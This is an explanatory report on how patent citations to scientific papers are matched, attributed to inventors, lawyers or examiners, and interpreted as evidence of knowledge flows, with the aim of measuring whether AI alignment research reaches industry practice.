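# Measuring how research papers reach practice: patent citations, product links and their use for AI alignment research

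## What a patent citation to a paper records, and what one would like it to record

Many patents cite scientific papers. Economists who study innovation collect millions of these citations and treat them as evidence that research has reached industry. If a drug patent cites an immunology paper, for example, perhaps someone read the paper and it helped them make the drug. Governments and foundations that fund research are interested in this evidence because most uses of a paper leave no record. People who fund or carry out AI alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and how to notice when they don't) also want to know whether their papers reach practice, but they have much sparser records to work from.

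These researchers would all like to observe a knowledge flow, in which the makers of a technology or practice use something they learned from a given source. But they can only observe a link, which is a recorded connection between one paper and one patent, product or practice document. How strongly a link suggests a knowledge flow depends on who added the reference and why, and in patents the reasons are mostly legal.

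### The parts of a patent

A patent lets an inventor stop others from making, using, selling or importing an invention, generally for up to 20 years from the application date, in return for disclosing how it works. The United States patent office, the USPTO, grants a patent only if the invention works, is new, is more than an obvious change to something that already exists, and comes with a clear description of how to make and use it. To judge whether the invention is new and not obvious, the office compares it with the prior art, the public knowledge that existed before the application, which includes papers and earlier patents. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, even the inventors' own earlier publications count as prior art in many countries.

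*Beyond the front page* (Verluise, Cristelli and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard layout of a US patent. The front page carries the bibliographic details, the abstract and the official list of prior art. Any drawings come next, followed by the specification. The specification begins with a written description of the invention, including its background and how to build it, and ends with the claims, which define what the owner can stop others from doing. A patent can cite a paper in the official list, which is called a front-page citation, or in the written description, which is called an in-text citation.

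Inventors supply the technical content of a patent. They often write much of the description themselves (Bryan, Ozcan and Sampat, 2019, *In-Text Patent Citations*). A patent lawyer or agent focuses mainly on the claims, which have larger legal consequences, and prepares the list of prior art for the patent office. An examiner then runs a separate search and decides whether to grant the patent.

### Why patents cite anything

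A reference on the front page of a US patent is there for different reasons from a citation in a scientific paper, which may give credit, back up a statement or show a command of the field. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Duty to disclose information material to patentability* requires every inventor on an application, every lawyer or agent who works on it, and anyone else with a substantive part in it to tell the patent office about all the information they know to be "material to patentability". The definition is narrow. A paper is material if it adds something to what the office already has and, alone or with other information, makes a case against granting a claim. It is also material if it contradicts an argument the applicant has made to the office.

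Applicants and their lawyers list the references they know of on a form called the information disclosure statement. Most of these references appear on the patent's front page as applicant citations, whether the inventor or the lawyer found them. The examiner adds others, and since 2001 an asterisk has marked these. The USPTO's *Advance Notice of Changes to "References Cited" on the Front Page* (2009), a reprint of a notice from November 2000, says the asterisk has no significance beyond showing that the examiner listed the reference. Examiners add only a small share of the citations to papers, as opposed to earlier patents.

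An applicant who hides known prior art may end up with a patent that no court will enforce. There is no penalty for citing too much, so lawyers tend to cite when in doubt. A lawyer who comes across a material paper years after the inventors finished their work must still disclose it. But the duty to disclose covers only what people know, so nobody has to search for prior art. Bryan and colleagues suggest that in some fields inventors avoid reading competitors' patents, for fear that a court would later treat an infringement as wilful.

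References in the description help meet another requirement, that the description enable the invention, so that a person skilled in the field could make and use it from the text without undue experimentation. Citing a paper is often the quickest way to do this. In one US patent, the applicant states only that the inventors obtained DNA from leaf tissue "according to Doyle and Doyle (1987)" instead of writing out the laboratory procedure. Applicants also cite papers in the description to show that the invention can physically work, or to contrast it with earlier work and so argue that it is new. Verluise and colleagues reason that inventors must have more influence over these references than over those on the front page, since a lawyer could hardly supply such technical detail alone. Their argument concerns references to earlier patents, but the legal reasoning applies equally to papers.

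The references in a patent's text and those on its front page overlap only partly. Bryan and colleagues searched US patents for articles from 244 prominent journals and found that 31 per cent of the in-text citations also appeared on the same patent's front page, while 24 per cent of the front-page citations also appeared in the text. Only 7 per cent of the in-text references in granted patents were missing from the initial application, whereas the front-page list grows while the lawyer and the examiner work on the case. European patent law has no duty of disclosure, so European patents tend to carry fewer front-page references, and differences between US and European counts partly reflect this difference in law.

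Neither list has to include everything the inventors learned from. The duty of disclosure does not cover the tools that helped build the invention, a paper that helped the team avoid a hopeless approach, or one that first showed there was a gap worth filling. The description could mention all of these, but the applicant may explain the background without citing anyone.

### How economists came to count citations

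Interest in references from patents to papers grew out of a dispute about research funding. In the 1960s the US Defense Department's Project Hindsight examined the development of 20 weapon systems and traced very few of the critical events to basic research. The National Science Foundation responded with TRACES, a study of five innovations, including the oral contraceptive and the videotape recorder, which found strong links to basic science in every case. According to Hammarfelt's *Linking science to technology* (2021), the problem with both studies was that someone had chosen the cases. Francis Narin, a driving force behind TRACES, wanted a measure that didn't depend on hand-picked cases. By 1980 he and his colleagues at the consultancy Computer Horizons had found one in the references that patents make to scientific papers.

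In an early check, *Validation study*, Carpenter and Narin (1983) asked 19 senior research managers to rank 24 technologies by their dependence on science. Patents in the eight top-ranked technologies averaged 0.92 front-page citations to journal papers, and patents in the bottom eight averaged 0.05. This eighteenfold gap is hard to dismiss, although Carpenter and Narin had picked half of the technologies because they already judged them dependent on science, which made a wide gap easier to find. Because the study compared whole technologies, it supports the view that fields with many such citations depend more on science, but it does not show whether any particular citation records a use of the paper.

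Other economists used patents that cite earlier patents to test whether knowledge spreads more easily to people nearby. Paul Krugman had written in 1991 that knowledge flows "leave no paper trail". In *Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations* (1992, published as a journal article in 1993), Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson proposed that citations are such a trail. They started from patents belonging to US universities and companies, identified about 10,000 later patents that cited them, and checked where the later inventors lived. They compared the results with a control rate meant to capture where people were already working on related technology. Citations to US patents came disproportionately from the United States, and from the same state and metropolitan area as the cited patent.

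Jaffe and colleagues acknowledged that the examiner might have added the reference, so the citing inventor may never have known of the earlier work, and that an inventor who did know of it may have gained nothing from it. They argued that such errors have no obvious reason to cluster geographically, so they would weaken a local pattern and could hardly create one. The true effect of distance was therefore, if anything, larger than their estimate. This argument holds up well for their purpose, but not for counting how many papers industry has used, because every mistaken link adds to that total.

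In 1997 Narin and colleagues reported that industrial patents cited a great deal of publicly funded research. The *New York Times* ran the story under the headline "Study Finds Public Science Is Pillar Of Industry", and a science policy adviser called the study a wake-up call for federal investment. Calling public science a pillar implies that industry would fail without it, which a list of references cannot establish.

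### Citation, use and dependence

Readers of such figures often treat three claims as one: that a document cites a paper (citation), that the inventors used the paper (use), and, most ambitiously, that they would have acted differently without it (dependence).

Suppose a firm patents a battery with a new coating. The front page cites a paper by Adeyemi, which the firm's lawyer found in a database after the engineers had finished and which none of the engineers has ever opened. This is citation without use. The description cites a paper by Brandt for the temperature at which to bake the coating. The engineers took the figure from Brandt, but an afternoon of tests would have given them the same number, so this is use without dependence. A third paper, by Castellano, had shown that the material everyone favoured would never last, and without it the engineers would have spent the project on that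 material. The patent does not cite Castellano, because an abandoned approach has no bearing on whether the coating is new. A dataset containing this patent would link it to Adeyemi and Brandt but not to Castellano, the paper that mattered most. The link to Adeyemi is a false positive, since nobody used the paper, and the missing link to Castellano is a false negative, since the engineers did use it.

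Anyone can check that a patent cites a paper by reading the patent. Showing that the inventors used the paper requires evidence from outside the patent, either their own account or some other record of their work. Showing that the invention depended on the paper requires a comparison with what people did where the paper was missing or arrived late, which is rarely available for a single invention.

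Scholars disagree about what a patent's citation of a paper shows. Meyer, in *Does science push technology?* (2000), looked at the front pages of patents on nanoscale technologies and concluded that the references hardly represented a direct link between paper and patent. In a review of the debate, Ke (2019), in *An analysis of the evolution of science-technology linkage in biomedicine*, cites work that takes the references as a sign that a technology and a piece of science are related, whether or not anything passed from one to the other. De Moya-Anegon, Lopez-Illescas and colleagues (2020), in *The citation impact of social sciences and humanities upon patentable technology*, report Anthony van Raan's view that references connect science and technology mainly at the aggregate level of fields or countries.

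Aggregating citations helps only with errors that average out. Ke found that the volume of citations from life science patents to biomedical papers doubled every 2.9 years over a long period. Growth that fast is hard to attribute to growth in use alone, since an increase in the number of patents would also contribute, as would lawyers including references more freely. Low counts are no easier to interpret. De Moya-Anegon and colleagues found that patents had cited about 2.7 per cent of some 23.5 million papers from 2008 to 2017. Some of the remaining papers were too recent for a patent citing them to have been granted, and an unknown number were in Castellano's position.

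### Documents that might stand in for patents

Alignment researchers usually hope to change how AI companies train, test or release their systems, and rarely set out to produce a patentable device. The obvious places to look for such changes are documents that the companies publish. A model card accompanies an AI model and describes its training, uses, tests and limits. A system card is a longer document that reports the safety tests and safeguards of a released AI system. Training reports describe parts of the training pipeline, which is the sequence of data, algorithms and stages that produces a model, though developers don't always describe it. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests for dangerous capabilities and what it does when it finds them. Someone deciding which alignment research to fund, or weighing a claim that a line of research has made AI safer,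 would want links from papers to these documents, because citations in other papers mostly show that other researchers noticed the work.

Citation, use and dependence do not always coincide here either. A company might cite a paper on deceptive models as background in a system card although its own tests did not draw on it, and its engineers might adopt a published training method without crediting anyone. Companies have no duty of disclosure in these documents, and no examiner adds the references they leave out, so a missing reference is even weaker evidence that a paper went unused than it is in a patent.

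It makes sense to learn the method on patents, where the records are large, before trying it on AI. The first step is to match each reference in a patent to a particular paper, because the reference is only a string of text, often with a misspelt name or a wrong year. The second is to find out who added the reference. Marx and Fuegi's *Reliance on Science in Patenting*, a public dataset, already holds much of what these steps produce. For each link, it records whether the applicant or the examiner added the reference, a confidence score from 1 to 10, and whether the reference appeared on the front page, in the text or in both. One can then test the links against what inventors and research managers report about their sources, and search for uses that no citation recorded. A patent may still never lead to anything that people buy or do, so one also has to trace the links to products and professional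 practice. After that, one can apply the same steps to alignment papers, starting with the few patents that cite them and moving on to the companies' own documents.

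## Matching the references in patents to scientific papers

Most references to papers on the front page of a US patent appear in a list that also includes everything else the patent cites except other patents. *Reliance on Science in Patenting* prints ten randomly chosen entries from these lists, six of which cite scientific work. The other four are a Compaq product bulletin, a Toshiba user's manual, a patent application and a reply to the patent office. In a larger sample of 1,000 entries, research assistants judged 546 to be scientific, so counting every entry as a citation to science would overstate the total by about 80 per cent.

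Even an entry that does cite a paper has no separate fields for author, title and year. Applicants abbreviate journal names, shorten or omit paper titles, and sometimes cite a working paper whose title changed before publication. A careful person could identify most of these papers, but US front pages from 1947 to 2018 contain about 36 million such entries. Marx and Fuegi matched them against the Microsoft Academic Graph, a free catalogue of more than 150 million papers. Checking every entry against every paper would have taken quadrillions of comparisons.

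### From a garbled reference to a match

One of the ten random entries lists the author as "Eisenschmidt et al." and the title as "Developing a programmed restriction endonuclease for highly specific DNA cleavage". It gives the journal, *Nucleic Acids Research*, as "Nubcleic Acids Res." and ends with "33(22):7039-47 (2005)", meaning volume 33, issue 22, pages 7039 to 7047. A program that required an exact match on the journal name would miss the paper.

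To narrow the search, Marx and Fuegi's program first looks in each entry for four-digit numbers that could be a year between 1800 and 2018. Only 2005 qualifies here, since 7039 is too large. The program then files a copy of the entry under each of its words and numbers, except common words such as "for". To find references to a 2005 paper by Eisenschmidt, it can search only the 2005 entries that contain that name.

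The program then makes a quick, loose comparison. For each paper in the catalogue, it looks for entries that contain the first author's surname, the year and one further detail, which can be the longest or second-longest word of the title or the first page number. In this case, any one of "endonuclease", "restriction" or 7039 would be enough. The program tolerates one wrong letter in the surname and a year that is off by one. This stage yields more than two billion candidate pairs, nearly all of them wrong. For example, the catalogue has over 11,000 papers from 2015 by people named Smith, and many of them will share a page number with some unrelated entry.

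The program then examines each candidate more closely and gives it a confidence score from 1 to 10. It takes four kinds of evidence into account:

- **Author.** Common surnames count for less, as do surnames that double as scientific terms, such as Diamond. Eisenschmidt is a rare name.
- **Title.** The program counts how many title words appear in the expected order. All ten do here, and a close match on a long title carries extra weight.
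- **Volume, issue and pages.** These numbers appear in the usual sequence, which rarely happens by chance. The program also recognises "47" as short for 7047.
- **Journal.** The misspelling probably earns no credit, but with so much else in agreement it hardly matters.

This entry should score at or near 10. If several papers fit an entry, the program keeps the one with the highest score.

Small errors in a reference can still make the program miss a match. If the applicant had typed 2003 instead of 2005, the program would have missed the paper even if the rest of the reference matched. It would also have missed the paper if the reference had misspelt both "endonuclease" and "restriction" and left out the first page number.

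References inside the written description have to be found before they can be matched, because nothing marks where they begin. Marx and Fuegi (2020), in *Understanding the Scientific Heritage of Innovation*, searched the full text of US patents since 1836 for numbers that could be years. They found about 70 million, took the 500 characters around each one, and discarded phrases such as "windows 2000" and "1900 angstroms". They also searched for journal names and for titles in quotation marks.

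Some in-text references can be understood only by reading the previous one. One patent cites "ibid., 70, 1293 (1973)" right after a 1972 paper by Cohen in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The program copies Cohen's name and the journal into the second reference and keeps the new year. The combined reference has two volume numbers and two page numbers, but Marx and Fuegi expect the right paper to score highest anyway.

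They also ran GROBID, a machine-learning tool that picks out the author, title and journal from running text. Of the final matches, 71 per cent were found by both GROBID and their hand-written rules, 23 per cent by the rules alone and 6 per cent by GROBID alone. Machine learning has since improved, and *Tracing science-technology-linkages* (Abbasiantaeb, Verberne and Wang, 2025) presents a newer pipeline for in-text references in US and European patents.

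### How many matches are right, and how many are missing

Precision and recall measure the quality of the matching. Precision, or accuracy, is the share of recorded links that are correct. Recall, or coverage, is the share of correct links that the program recorded. A link is correct if the patent cites the paper, whether or not the inventors used it.

To estimate precision on the front page, Marx and Fuegi had 100 links checked by hand at each confidence score. For recall they needed references whose answers someone already knew, so research assistants looked up 501 of them in the catalogue. Marx and Fuegi never saw these references, which kept them from tuning the program to the test. *Reliance on Science in Patenting* reports the results at each cut-off:

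| Lowest score kept | Links kept | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.6 million | 100% | 84.6% |
| 9 | 15.3 million | 99.96% | 87.6% |
| 7 | 16.0 million | 99.8% | 90.8% |
| 4 | 16.4 million | 99.5% | 92.8% |
| 3 | 16.7 million | 98.8% | 93.0% |
| 1 | 17.7 million | 93.9% | 93.4% |

A stricter cut-off removes false links but also loses true ones. The precision column is an average over all the links kept, so it doesn't show how poor the weakest ones are. At a score of exactly 3, 41 of the 100 links were wrong. Lowering the cut-off from 4 to 3 therefore adds roughly 120,000 false links and recovers only one more of the 501 test references. This may do little harm in a study of millions of patents, but if a paper's only link has a score of 3, the odds that the link is right are not much better than even. Marx and Fuegi advise most users to keep scores of 4 and above. With a small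 sample, it makes sense to keep the weaker links and check them by hand.

The recall figures also leave out papers missing from the catalogue. The research assistants started with 546 scientific references but found only 501 of the papers in the Microsoft Academic Graph. If the other 45 count as misses, recall at a cut-off of 4 falls from 93 to 85 per cent.

In-text references are harder to match than those on the front page. Four research assistants went through 9,000 random patents, and Marx and Fuegi kept the 5,939 citations that more than one assistant had found independently. Marx and Fuegi's *Reliance on Science by Inventors* (2020) reports 87.6 per cent coverage at 99.4 per cent accuracy with a cut-off score of 4. Accepting accuracy of a little over 93 per cent raises coverage above 90 per cent. Requiring a score of 10 reduces coverage to 57 per cent, a much larger loss than on the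 front page.

The 87.6 per cent figure covers only references in which the applicant got the year and the first author's surname right. The journal version, *Reliance on science by inventors* (Marx and Fuegi, 2022), reports 78 per cent coverage of the full test set at the same accuracy. That is the better guide to how much a dataset will miss, because real patents also contain garbled references. Coverage probably varies over time as well, because the text of patents from before 1976 comes from scanned pages full of misread letters. Some of the apparent growth in citations since then may just reflect cleaner text.

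A project confined to one field can use a simpler method. In *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research*, Ke (2018) entered each whole reference into the search engine of PubMed, a catalogue of biomedical papers. If that failed, he used software to split the reference into author, journal, year and so on, and searched again. In a manual check of 208 references, the method missed 6 of the 123 that had a match and produced no false matches.

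### What in-text citations add

The first in-text dataset held 13.1 million citations from US patents. Adding European patents brought the total to nearly 16 million, and the journal version has 16.8 million. Marx and Fuegi originally estimated that in-text citations had fallen from 80 per cent of all patent citations to papers in the late 1970s to under 40 per cent, but the journal version gives a fall from two-thirds to about one-third.

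Most of the change came from rapid growth in front-page lists. A patent lawyer whom Marx and Fuegi interviewed tells clients to leave citations out of the description because they do not affect the patent's legal scope. Someone who tracks only in-text citations could mistake the effect of such advice for a decline in the use of science.

In-text and front-page citations also tend to go to different papers. Marx and Fuegi found that papers cited in the text are on average 16.6 years older than the patent, compared with 14.4 years for those cited on the front page. In-text citations also cover a wider range of disciplines and go to papers from further away. About 6 per cent of them are to a paper by one of the patent's own inventors, compared with 10 per cent on the front page. Within the same company and area of technology, front-page citations recur in the following year's patents 40 per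 cent more often than in-text citations.

Marx and Fuegi take this as a sign that inventors know the literature more broadly than the lawyers who compile the front page. They may be right, but the purpose of the description could also explain some of the pattern, since the standard laboratory procedures that applicants cite there are often decades old and come from other fields. An older paper, or one from a more distant field, did not necessarily influence the invention more.

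The balance between in-text and front-page citations also differs by technology. In-text citations slightly outnumber front-page ones in chemistry and metallurgy. They are rare in electricity and in physics, the class that includes computing, and mechanical engineering patents have almost none. Comparisons between fields can therefore depend on which part of the patent one searches.

To see how much in-text citations matter, Marx and Fuegi repeated two studies from 2017 that had used only front-page citations. In one, Ahmadpoor and Jones measured how many citation steps separate patents from scientific papers. A patent that cites a paper directly is one step away, a patent that cites such a patent is two steps away, and so on. When Marx and Fuegi included in-text citations, the share of patents one step away rose from 21 to 29 per cent.

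In the other study, Li, Azoulay and Sampat found that 31 per cent of 365,380 grants from the US National Institutes of Health had led to papers later cited by companies' life science patents. Marx and Fuegi's figure was 44 per cent, but in-text citations account for only part of the difference. They report that 26,864 grants were linked only through the text of a patent, and without these their figure would still be about 37 per cent. The remaining six points must come from better matching or from small differences in how they rebuilt the sample. Two careful teams can therefore get noticeably different answers from the same front pages, so a study should report its matching method along with its result.

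### Choices that change the count

An analyst has to choose a patent office before counting references. US patents list more references, so a paper that matters mainly to European firms may look less useful than it is. Mixing offices can also distort comparisons of who supplied the references. Marx and Fuegi's data label references from outside the United States "examiner" unless the record indicates otherwise, so an apparent difference in who supplied them can reflect a difference between countries.

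Companies often patent one invention in several countries, so counting individual patents would count the same invention several times. In *Science Quality and the Value of Inventions*, Poege, Harhoff and colleagues (2019) instead counted patent families, which are groups of related patents covering one invention. Of 4.8 million families with at least one grant from the US or European patent office, about one million cited a paper the researchers could identify.

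Grouping patents into families does not remove every kind of repetition. Among the papers cited most on the front pages of US patents, twelve have between 2,781 and 2,829 citations each, and most of the twelve concern oxide semiconductors. Such similar totals are unlikely to have arisen independently. It seems that one applicant, or a few, attached much the same list of papers to about 2,800 patents. If so, these thousands of links reflect very few separate decisions to cite the papers. Counting how many different companies cite a paper would be a more sensible measure.

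Another choice is whether to include patent applications that were rejected or are still pending. A rejected application may still describe an invention that drew on a paper, and applications are usually published well before a patent is granted. They are best suited to matching in-text citations, because the front-page list of references is still growing when an application is published.

The analyst also has to decide how to date each citation. Ke used the patent's grant year, while Poege and colleagues dated each patent family by its first filing. The filing date is closer to when the inventors could have used the paper, because the grant date also includes the time the patent office took to decide.

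### Why recent papers look unused

Patents are slow to cite papers. Ke followed 919,000 biomedical papers cited by US patents and found that, for most of them, patent citations lagged behind citations from other papers by a median of six years. The averages of 14.4 and 16.6 years in Marx and Fuegi's data measure the age of the papers that patents cite, not how long a new paper waits for its first patent citation. Old papers can raise these averages because they can go on collecting citations for decades.

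Citations made after a dataset's end date are missing from it, a problem called truncation. The release of Marx and Fuegi's data on the *Reliance on Science* dataset page runs through 2022. By then a paper from 2010 had had twelve years to attract citations and a paper from 2020 only two. The newer paper would look much less useful even if the two were equally useful, and a chart of citations by publication year would slope downwards at the end for the same reason. The shortfall starts before the final year because the data cover granted patents, so an application filed in 2020 and still under examination at the end of 2022 would be missing.

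The simplest way to allow for the delay before patents cite a paper is to leave recent papers out. Tao, Thelwall and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Estimate the Likely Technological Impact of Scientific Research?*, collected their data in January 2026 but included no papers published after 2015, so that each had at least ten years to gather patent citations. This approach is sound, but it leaves out the past decade of research.

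One can also count only the citations made within a fixed period, such as five years after publication. This treats old and new papers alike but favours fields where patents cite research sooner. *Linking Science and Industry* (Dorta-González, Rodríguez-Caro and Dorta-González, 2025) used papers from 2014 to 2023 and included publication year in its statistical model. Including the year helps when comparing papers of the same age, but it cannot account for citations that have not been made yet, so an analyst can learn almost nothing from a 2023 paper's lack of patent citations.

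### A recent use of the data: open access and patents

Maddi, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Discoverability matters*, used Marx and Fuegi's links to study whether a paper's route to publication affects its use in patents. Their version of the dataset has 44.8 million references, of which 64 per cent are only on the patent's front page, 28 per cent only in the text, and 8 per cent in both. They drew a random sample of 50,000 papers from each group and compared them with all research articles in OpenAlex, a free catalogue that replaced the discontinued Microsoft Academic Graph in the dataset. They compared papers within broad fields because publishing habits differ between, say, medicine and physics.

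Papers can be free to read in several ways. "Bronze" papers are free on the publisher's website but have no clear open licence. "Hybrid" papers are open articles in subscription journals. "Gold" journals are fully open and usually charge authors, while "diamond" journals are fully open and charge nobody. Bronze papers were about 1.9 times as common among front-page citations as in the literature as a whole, and 2.4 times as common among in-text citations. Hybrid papers were about as common on the front page as in the literature, but nearly twice as common in the text. Gold papers were less than a third as common in the text as in the literature. Diamond papers were about a seventh as common on the front page as in the literature, and an eleventh as common in the text.

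Maddi and colleagues also used a language model to measure how similar each cited paper's abstract was to the patent's, and found that gold papers were slightly closer than the rest. They conclude that patents are more likely to cite papers that are easy to find through established publishers and search tools, which are not necessarily the papers closest to the invention.

The second part of this is based on very small differences. Across about two million links, the average similarity was 0.892 for gold open-access papers and 0.888 for paywalled papers, a gap of less than a fifth of a standard deviation. After controlling for field, year and citation impact, the two groups did not differ reliably.

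The differences between the shares are much larger, but the delay before patents cite papers may explain part of them. Maddi and colleagues adjusted the comparison for field but not for publication year. Patents tend to cite papers that are well over a decade old, and many gold and diamond journals are fairly young, so their papers have had less time to attract citations. Bronze papers include many older articles that publishers have opened up. Comparing papers from the same field and year would show how much of the gap remains.

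## Separating the inventor's references from the examiner's and the lawyer's

Matching a reference to the right paper does not show whether an inventor, a lawyer or an examiner added it to the patent. Since 2001, asterisks have marked the examiners' references, which let economists measure the examiners' share for the first time.

Most of these economists counted citations to earlier patents, not to papers. Their work shows how examiners and lawyers can distort a citation record, but the shares of citations they add are quite different for papers.

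### How much of the list comes from the examiner

Alcácer and Gittelman (2006), in *Patent Citations as a Measure of Knowledge Flows*, found that examiners had inserted two-thirds of the citations on the average patent, and every citation on 40 per cent of patents. An earlier draft, *How do I know what you know?* (Alcácer and Gittelman, 2004), covers all of the roughly 443,000 US patents from January 2001 to August 2003 and attributes about 40 per cent of their 5.4 million citations to examiners.

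The two shares differ because patents' reference lists vary greatly in length. Suppose one patent cites three earlier patents, all added by the examiner, and another cites 30, of which the examiner added nine. The examiner's share is 100 per cent on the first patent and 30 per cent on the second, an average of 65 per cent. If we pool the citations, examiners added 12 of 33, or 36 per cent. Applicants supply most of the references on the very long lists, which carry the most weight in the pooled share. The pooled share is the relevant one for counting links, and the average is more relevant when describing each patent by its references.

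Two-thirds is probably slightly too high for the examiner's share. The draft gives 67 per cent in its text but 63 per cent in its table. *Applicant and examiner citations in U.S. patents* (Alcácer, Gittelman and Sampat, 2009) also reports 63 per cent for patents from these years. In that paper, differences between firms explained most of the variation in the examiner's share. The share was highest for foreign applicants, and was also higher for firms with many patents and in electronics, communications and computing.

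Many firms won patents without supplying any citations. They probably left the search to the examiner, since it's unlikely that their engineers had learned nothing from earlier work. A difference between two firms' applicant citations may therefore reflect how their legal departments handle citations more than how much their researchers used earlier work.

### Why this is bias and not just noise

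Jaffe and colleagues argued that examiners' additions could obscure a geographic pattern but were unlikely to create one. To test whether these additions are random, Alcácer and Gittelman drew a random sample of 1,500 patents with about 16,000 citations to earlier patents. They expected inventors to know best the earlier patents close to them in place, organisation, technology and time, and examiners to add the rest.

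| | Applicant citations | Examiner citations |
|---|---|---|
| No inventor in the same country | 34% | 47% |
| Average distance | 2,197 miles | 2,605 miles |
| No inventor in the same state (US pairs only) | 70% | 73% |
| Different technology class | 49% | 38% |
| Same inventor and same company | 3.9% | 4.6% |
| Average gap in application dates | 9.8 years | 7.1 years |

The geographic results fit the expectation, although the gap within the United States is small. Citations between patents of the same firm also fit it. After controlling for the other features, the odds that a citation came from the examiner were 78 per cent higher if the two patents belonged to different firms.

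The results for technology and age are the opposite. Examiners cited newer patents and kept closer to the citing patent's technology class. Alcácer and Gittelman suggest that the classes match because an examiner classifies an application while searching for prior art. Examiners also favoured patents they knew. The odds that a citation came from the examiner were nearly twice as high if the same person had examined both the citing and the cited patent.

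These differences are systematic, so a larger sample does not remove them. A researcher who used the pooled list to estimate the age of the technology inventors build on would get 8.7 years, compared with 9.8 for the applicants' citations alone. Where the two kinds of citation are similar, as they are for distances within the United States, the pooled average is about right but looks more precise than it is, because at most 9,400 of the 16,000 citations reflect what inventors knew.

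The oddest result is that examiners were more likely than applicants to cite inventors' own earlier patents. Alcácer and Gittelman put this down to poor practice, because inventors can hardly have forgotten their own patents and the lawyers consulted for the study saw no advantage in leaving them out. Whatever the reason, an examiner's asterisk does not show that the inventor was unaware of the earlier work.

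Rankings also depend on whose citations one counts. Of 1,175 patents from 1998 that were among the most cited 1 per cent, only 17 per cent were in the top 1 per cent for both applicants' and examiners' citations. Another 47 per cent were in the top 1 per cent only when counting applicants' citations, and 24 per cent only when counting examiners'. The two groups' choices were more alike for older patents, perhaps because applicants learn from examiners which patents to cite.

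Alcácer and Gittelman still thought that citations contain a signal of knowledge flows, since US law gives inventors strong reasons to disclose what they know. They objected to treating the citations examiners add as harmless noise. They also suspected that applicant citations were an imperfect measure of what inventors know, because lawyers help choose them. They could not test this properly because lawyers had worked on about 95 per cent of the pairs.

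### Comparing references on the same patent

Patents with many examiner citations differ from others in many ways, including the applicant's country and the technology. Thompson (2006) avoided this problem by comparing the examiner's and the applicant's references on the same patent. Both sets share an invention, inventors and a date, so the comparison doesn't need a similar patent as a control. Thompson and Fox-Kean had argued a year earlier that the controls in Jaffe and colleagues' study were too crude, because patents in one broad class can cover quite different technologies.

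*Patent Citation Data in Social Science Research* (Jaffe and de Rassenfosse, 2016) reports Thompson's finding that applicant citations were about 20 per cent more likely than examiner citations to match the citing patent's country. This supports the idea that applicants' references contain some of what inventors know from their surroundings. But Thompson also found that both kinds of citation clustered by state and metropolitan area. Examiners do not hear about inventions from the applicant's neighbours, so part of this clustering must reflect where industries are located. That weakens the claim that examiners' additions have no reason to cluster.

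This kind of comparison can use only patents that have both kinds of reference. In the 2001–2003 data, about 40 per cent of patents had only examiner citations and another 8 per cent had no citations, so the comparison leaves out nearly half of all patents.

### Examiners add few of the papers

Examiners supply a much smaller share of the citations to papers than of those to earlier patents. Lemley and Sampat (2012), in *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes*, followed nearly 10,000 US applications from January 2001, of which 6,528 had become published patents when they collected the citations. They report that examiners supplied 43.6 per cent of the citations to earlier patents but only 9.5 per cent of those to other prior art, which includes papers as well as material such as product manuals. Their averages per patent imply about 54 and 10 per cent, so the figure for other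 prior art is more dependable.

One reason is that papers are harder to search. Patents share a common format and are stored in databases built for examiners, while papers are scattered and take longer to understand. Examiners spend an average of only 18 hours on each application, spread over several years, and they get no credit toward promotions or bonuses for searching.

Whether an examiner adds a paper also depends on who the examiner is. The technical unit that handled a patent explains 22 per cent of the variation in how many publications examiners add, and adding the individual examiner to the model raises this to 63 per cent. After a correction for the large number of examiners in the model, these figures are 19 and 42 per cent. New examiners add about one publication for every five patents, and those with eight or more years' experience add roughly 40 per cent fewer.

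The critique of examiner citations is much weaker for papers cited on the front pages of US patents, because an analyst can drop the examiners' references and still keep about nine-tenths of the links. The larger problem is finding out what the remaining links represent.

### European and Japanese references

Applicants to the European Patent Office (EPO), by contrast, have no duty of disclosure, so most references come from the examiner's search report, which is meant to cover the relevant material in as few documents as possible. Jaffe and de Rassenfosse report that the inventors' share of references in EPO patents fell from about 14 per cent in 1985 to 9 per cent in 2000. The share was over 20 per cent in organic chemistry and 4 per cent in information technology. Japan has required applicants to disclose prior art since 2002, but they still supplied only about 8 per cent of citations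 after the change.

European examiners record why they cite a document. An X marks a document that by itself casts doubt on whether the invention is patentable, a Y marks one that does so in combination with another document, and an A marks general background. These letters are a good guide to how close a document is to the invention, but they don't show whether the inventor had read it.

Comparing technologies by total citations can also understate how much they differ, because examiners' references even out the totals. Azagra-Caro, Mattsson and Perruchas (2011) found in *Smoothing the Lies* that applicants cite more in technologies with a stronger base in science. Examiners add about the same number of references whether or not the applicant has supplied any.

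The nationality of the cited patents also depends on the office. In a study of about 657,000 inventions patented at both the US office and the EPO, more than 65 per cent of the patents cited by the US office were American, compared with under 40 per cent of those cited by the EPO. The inventors had learned from the same sources in either case, so the difference must come from the offices and their procedures.

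### What the label "applicant" covers

Marx and Fuegi write that inventors add most of the citations to papers. But citations labeled as the applicant's can come from either the inventors or their lawyers. Jaffe and de Rassenfosse describe a study by Wagner, Hoisl and Thoma, who found that firms with outside patent lawyers were more likely to cite documents their law firm already had on file. Wagner and colleagues conclude that law firms spread knowledge between regions. Jaffe and de Rassenfosse interpret the finding more bluntly, as lawyers citing documents their clients have never heard of.

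Some "applicant" references come from examiners. If a company files for the same invention in Europe, a European examiner may find a paper, and the company's US lawyer then has to disclose it to the US office, which lists it on the patent's front page as an applicant citation. Conversely, Verluise and colleagues explain that an examiner who confirms that an applicant's reference is relevant may relabel it as the examiner's own.

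Applicants also decide how much to disclose. Some cite out of caution, and some may list hundreds of harmless documents to hide a damaging one. Sampat found in 2010 that applicants supply more prior art for their more important inventions. They also search more in drugs and chemicals, where individual patents matter, than in computing and electronics, where firms tend to build large portfolios.

Other firms may withhold references they know about. Nobody can observe this directly, so Lampe (2012) counted a document as withheld if a firm had cited it on an earlier patent but left it out of a later one to which it was relevant. By this measure, applicants withheld between 21 and 33 per cent of relevant citations. The range was 25 to 42 per cent for computers and electronics, and 8 to 22 per cent for drugs and chemicals.

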